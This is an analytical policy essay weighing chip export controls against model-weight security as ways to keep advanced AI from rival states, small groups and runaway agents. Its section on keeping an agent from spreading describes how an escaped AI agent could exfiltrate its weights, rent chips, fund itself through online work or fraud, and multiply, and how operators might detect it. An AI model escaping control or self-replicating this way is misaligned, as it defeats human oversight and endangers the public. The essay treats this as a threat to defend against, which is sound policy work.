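A rival's intelligence service needs to steal a set of weights only once, and the developer may never find out. Reportedly, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has enough security to stop a leading state from doing this. But the stolen model will become outdated, so the rival would have to keep stealing to stay level with the leader, or learn to train equally good models, which takes chips.

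Chip controls therefore work better for this aim, although Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite the restrictions. They also burden other countries the most. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country could have imported only 49,901 H100-equivalents through the ordinary route by the end of 2027, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The middle tier included Poland, India, Switzerland and Malaysia. Malaysia was on course to increase its data-centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

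The cap was meant to keep these countries a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP. But a single cluster of 49,901 H100s could finish a training run of that size in about 58 days at 40% utilisation. The rule would have annoyed dozens of friendly governments and still let a determined government train such a model. The November 2026 rule requires licences for far fewer countries, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

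### Denying one ability to many people

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, uses the cult as an example of a group with limited expertise that a capable model could make far more dangerous.

A group like that wouldn't need many chips. The 2-trillion-parameter example model runs on 38 H100s. If each rents for $2 an hour, a week costs:

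38 × $2 × 168 hours ≈ $13,000

Limits on large clusters would not stop this, and the group could pay much less by buying answers from a hosting company. Heim and colleagues warn that a limit low enough to catch dangerous specialised models would also catch many harmless projects of the same size.

Controls on weights fit this aim better. Small groups can't usually break into a well-defended company, so security far too weak to stop China might still keep them out. They are more likely to wait for someone to publish a capable model. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes an international agreement, inspired by the Biological Weapons Convention, not to publish the weights of models as good as expert virologists.

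China's Commerce Ministry has expressed a similar worry. Its spokesperson said some technologies in its October draft could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them, Global Times reported. But under the draft, open releases would get licences more or less automatically, and they would be the easiest way for non-state actors to acquire these technologies.

Once a model's weights are published, a government can act only on the people who help others use the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at this point if they target the right chokepoints. Companies that rent out chips are one possible chokepoint, though a customer refused by one company can try another.

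### Keeping an agent from spreading

An agent can't spread until a copy of its weights leaves the developer's machines. Besides limiting outgoing data, developers can make it harder for the model to break out by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks and limiting the model's hacking ability, as *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model outside that data centre and might be able to train the hacking ability back in.

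Once a copy is outside, it needs chips to run. At $2 an hour for each of 38 H100s, one copy of the example model costs about $1,800 a day. By the earlier estimate, it could support about 37 agents, so each would have to earn roughly $49 a day to pay for the chips. A capable agent could probably earn that through ordinary online work, let alone fraud. The price of chips alone may therefore do little to stop an agent from multiplying.

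The owner of the chips can do more, by refusing to rent to a runaway agent or by switching off its copies. Heim and colleagues point out that data-centre operators can see which chips a customer uses, when it uses them and how much internet traffic passes through. Running a model for customers produces constant traffic, while training mostly uses data stored nearby. These signs wouldn't clearly identify a runaway agent, because its traffic would look much like that of any company with a chatbot, so operators would also need to know who the customer is.

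This aim requires controls on both weights and chips. Weight security has to prevent the first escape, and chip controls have to limit how far the agent can spread if it escapes.

| Aim and control | What it has to stop | How failure shows | Can a government reverse it? | How long it holds | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state: chips | Large supplies of advanced chips | Gradually, in prices and trade figures | Partly, by restricting later supplies | Years, until the rival makes enough chips | Countries that want data centres |
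| Rival state: weights | Every theft by a leading intelligence service | Perhaps never | No, but the stolen model ages | Until the first theft | Researchers, whose work slows down |
| Small groups: chips | A few dozen chips, or an account with a host | Often only after an attack | Hosts can close accounts | Hardly at all | Ordinary customers, who face checks |
| Small groups: weights | Every leak and every publication, in any country | At once if someone publishes the file | No | Months, unless other developers hold back | People who would have used the open model |
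| Spreading agent: chips | Rentals and break-ins that give it room to run | In bills, power use and traffic | Yes, for the copies someone finds | As long as each copy needs many chips | Ordinary customers, who face checks |
| Spreading agent: weights | The first copy that leaves | In network logs, if someone is watching | Only by finding every copy | Until an escape, a theft or a publication | Researchers, whose work slows down |

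### Chips first

Heim and colleagues argue that controlling chips is feasible, though they don't claim it solves every problem. They also argue that compute matters a great deal, because the amount used to train leading systems grew 350 million-fold in 13 years.

Control over chips could also serve purposes other than denying them to a rival, and these don't require an export ban. If cloud companies reported very large projects, a regulator might get early warning of a jump in capabilities. A government could give chips to university researchers or to public health projects. It could also hold a large reserve of compute and release more or less of it to influence the pace of AI progress.

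Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put the argument for compute more strongly. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, and scaling laws that have held over fifteen orders of magnitude. But over such a wide range, a correlation can be high even if developers with similar amounts of compute get quite different results. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to the gap between American and Chinese models, which is smaller than the difference in training compute would suggest.

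Controlling only chips has a more serious weakness. Much of the harm people fear comes from finished models, which small clusters can run. Heim and colleagues would exempt such clusters, so their version of the policy leaves this harm to other measures.

### Weights as the urgent gap

RAND calls the weights a "critical leverage point" because they are the product of everything a developer spent on data, algorithms and compute, so whoever takes them gets the benefit of that spending. Ro Khanna's warning about a theft by China rests on the same point.

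The best argument for acting on weights first is that nobody can take back weights once they are stolen, whereas a government can tighten a weak chip control a year later and still affect most of the chips a rival will ever own. RAND concluded in 2024 that, if AI systems improve quickly, developers need to start investing in security at once, and far more than they would by default.

One reply is that a rival can get much of the benefit of a model without stealing its weights. CNAS (2026) argues that distillation gets around the weight security American companies have paid for, because it needs only the model's answers. Once one Chinese developer has trained its own model on those answers, other Chinese developers can freely train on that model. Distillation also produces training data on American chips, which leaves Chinese developers' own chips free for other work. But distillation can't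 replace pre-training or capture what the original model refuses to answer, whereas stealing the weights gives a rival the whole model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* raises a harder objection: it calls "superpower-proof" security, the kind that could stop a leading state, implausible. It estimates that a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would have trouble getting a security clearance. Removing them would send much of that talent to other countries, including China. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the research group MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad.

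That objection applies more to the highest levels of security than to the whole programme. A company can keep fewer copies, encrypt them and limit outgoing data without dismissing anyone. These measures would help against criminals and insiders, the thieves *Superintelligence Strategy* puts most emphasis on stopping, even if a determined state could still get through. The paper treats publishing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction as far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing it.

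### Both together

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use both controls, mainly against terrorists and other small groups. They call control of chips "compute security" and the protection of weights and research ideas "information security". They would also add safeguards to the models that the public can use. For example, a developer might answer a verified virologist's questions but refuse the same questions from an anonymous account.

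*Superintelligence Strategy* relies chiefly on deterrence against rival states. It predicts that any country that seems close to dominating the others through AI will face sabotage, starting with spying and hacking and possibly escalating to attacks on data centres. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat may be frightening enough to deter states, but it could also start the conflict it is supposed to prevent, particularly if one side mistakes an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project.

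The two controls could still reinforce each other against a rival state, because it can get a leading model by training one or by stealing one. Suppose it has a 90% chance of training one within some period and a 60% chance of stealing one, and the two are independent. Chip controls cut the chance of training to 30%, and better security cuts the chance of theft to 20%. The chance that the rival gets the model is:

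1 − (1 − chance of training) × (1 − chance of theft)

The last column adds a two-in-three chance that someone publishes an equivalent model, as in the earlier example of five fairly cautious developers.

| Controls | Rival gets the model, if nobody publishes | Rival gets the model, if someone may publish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% |
| Chips only | 72% | 91% |
| Weights only | 92% | 97% |
| Both | 44% | 82% |

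If nobody publishes, chip controls alone lower the rival's chance by 24 percentage points and weight security alone lowers it by 4, but together they lower it by 52. Each control is more effective when the other is in place. Weight security achieves little while the rival can easily train its own model.

Chip controls also give the rival a stronger motive to steal the weights. If the rival responded by putting more effort into espionage, and its chance of stealing them rose from 60% to 80%, its overall chance of getting the model under chip controls alone would be 86%, and the controls would lose more than half their benefit. A government that restricts chips therefore has more reason to protect weights than one that sells chips freely.

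These percentages are invented, but with most other numbers, a likely publication would still reduce the value of both controls at once. Combined rules can even make publication more attractive. The AI Diffusion Rule covered both chips and weights but exempted published weights, and CSIS warned that this would encourage middle-tier countries to turn to open models. China, the largest contributor to open models, would then gain influence from a rule meant to protect the American lead.

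### What a stolen model is worth to someone short of chips

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee, who writes about AI security, doubts that a thief could make much money from stolen weights. He calls the post hastily written, and it gives more reasons than figures. He argues that a state with few chips couldn't run a public service as cheaply as OpenAI does, and that the weights would reveal the model's architecture but not much about how to train its successor. Other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts that it would be worth much to them if open models are only a couple of months behind.

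The computing time a thief saves is fairly easy to estimate. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 2.9 million H100-days. At $2 an hour, that comes to:

2.9 million × 24 × $2 ≈ $139 million

This is close to Banerjee's guess, though it leaves out experiments, failed runs, data and salaries, which a thief also avoids. The time saved by theft depends on the thief. A company with 2,900 H100s would need 1,000 days for the run, and the model would be obsolete by then. Unless somebody publishes such a model, stealing the weights is practically the only way for that company to get one while it is still new.

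By ChinaTalk's estimate, all the chips that Chinese companies can use would together supply 2.9 million H100-days of compute in about one day. No single company could use all of those chips, but for China as a whole, a stolen model would save relatively little compute. It would mainly save the time Chinese developers need to work out how to train such a model, and they would still have to work that out to build the next one.

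Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. If a model made research five times as fast, a country that stole it could catch up with the owner and perhaps overtake it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock, and estimates that even a tenfold overall acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year.

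Chip controls might not prevent a large state from doing this. At the rate estimated earlier, where 757 H100s ran 750 agents, 10,000 agents would need about 10,000 H100s, less than half a per cent of what Chinese companies can use. But the agents would also have to test their ideas by training models, and those experiments could easily take more chips than the agents themselves. Chip controls would then limit how fast the stolen agents could advance the research. If the experiments need few chips, chip controls would offer little protection, and guarding an unreleased model of this kind would be much more important than guarding one already on sale.

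### Resilience as the main defence

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience rather than on either control, meaning that society prepares before harm occurs so that it does less damage. For example, preparing for AI-written phishing emails means improving email filters and browsers, and preparing for an engineered virus means having the same disease monitoring and vaccine capacity that a natural pandemic requires.

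Critics of nonproliferation have two main objections. First, the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever stricter controls and nearly worldwide cooperation to keep them effective. Second, nonproliferation concentrates AI in a few companies. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it. Better defences, by contrast, are useful whether an attacker used a stolen model, a published one or no AI at all.

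This approach works best where defenders can act quickly. The maker of a web browser can use AI to find flaws and send out repairs within days, though an attacker needs only one flaw that the maker missed. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives examples where defenders can't act quickly. Software in power grids and water systems may go years or decades without a repair because the system can't stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Many biological viruses still have no cure, and an outbreak grows while scientists look for one.

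The two camps are closer on policy than this suggests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider nonproliferation a temporary measure that gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor would want governments to do those things anyway. The two camps disagree about whether restrictions provide enough time to justify their drawbacks.

Graylin and Rosenwasser object to denial for a different reason. They think it drives away customers and weakens American influence without preserving the United States' lead. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models available to the world, regulate them at home, and cooperate with other countries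 where they share an interest. They add that regulation need not stop a country's AI industry, since developers in China had filed more than 700 models for official review by the end of 2025.

OpenRouter's usage figures probably overstate the shift, because its customers like to compare and switch models. A company that buys everything directly from OpenAI doesn't need it. Popularity also doesn't measure ability, since cheap models attract a lot of routine work. Like the comparison with enriched uranium, the argument is stronger against withdrawing deployed models than against guarding weights.

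### Why Washington controls chips and Beijing drafts rules on weights

The United States has the most AI chips and the best closed models, but it now has an export rule only for chips. China, which is short of chips but is a leading publisher of models, has drafted controls on weights. Each government may be restricting what other countries need from it. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so the US government can withhold them. China has few advanced chips to withhold, but businesses and governments abroad increasingly build on Chinese models.

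The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* notes that China's draft export rules let foreigners use Chinese models through an API, which keeps them dependent on a Chinese provider, but require a licence to transfer the weights, which would end that dependence. It adds that several listed technologies, such as software for training one model on chips from different makers, pose no particular risk of misuse but help Chinese companies cope with American chip controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) places the draft in a catalogue that in recent years has mostly covered products other countries depend on, such as rare earths and battery materials.

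There may also be other reasons for the draft. ChinaTalk thinks some of it is about protecting intellectual property, which Xi Jinping has described as a matter of national security. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the draft partly as a response to Western countries' own requirements for control over AI and other key technologies (Associated Press, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Boston 25 News).

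Beijing may not have settled on one purpose. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi called for openness in a July speech and immediately afterward for "security and controllability", and that Chinese law treats development and security as equally important. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, sees the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off its open models, though it isn't doing so now.

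Washington's choice also has a commercial explanation. The leading American developers already keep their best weights private to protect their income, so a rule against sending those weights abroad would change little. Most of China's leading developers publish theirs, so requiring a licence gives Beijing a say in their release that it wouldn't otherwise have. The Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American AI. When it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, an official promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing AI with trusted countries, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

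Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis had earlier said that any American president must decide whether the world's dependence on American models is worth more than denying those models to rivals. He also noted that NTIA advised against restricting the open models available in 2024 but wanted the government to keep the ability to restrict later ones. China's draft takes much the same approach, except that Beijing is writing the power to restrict models into its export rules in advance.
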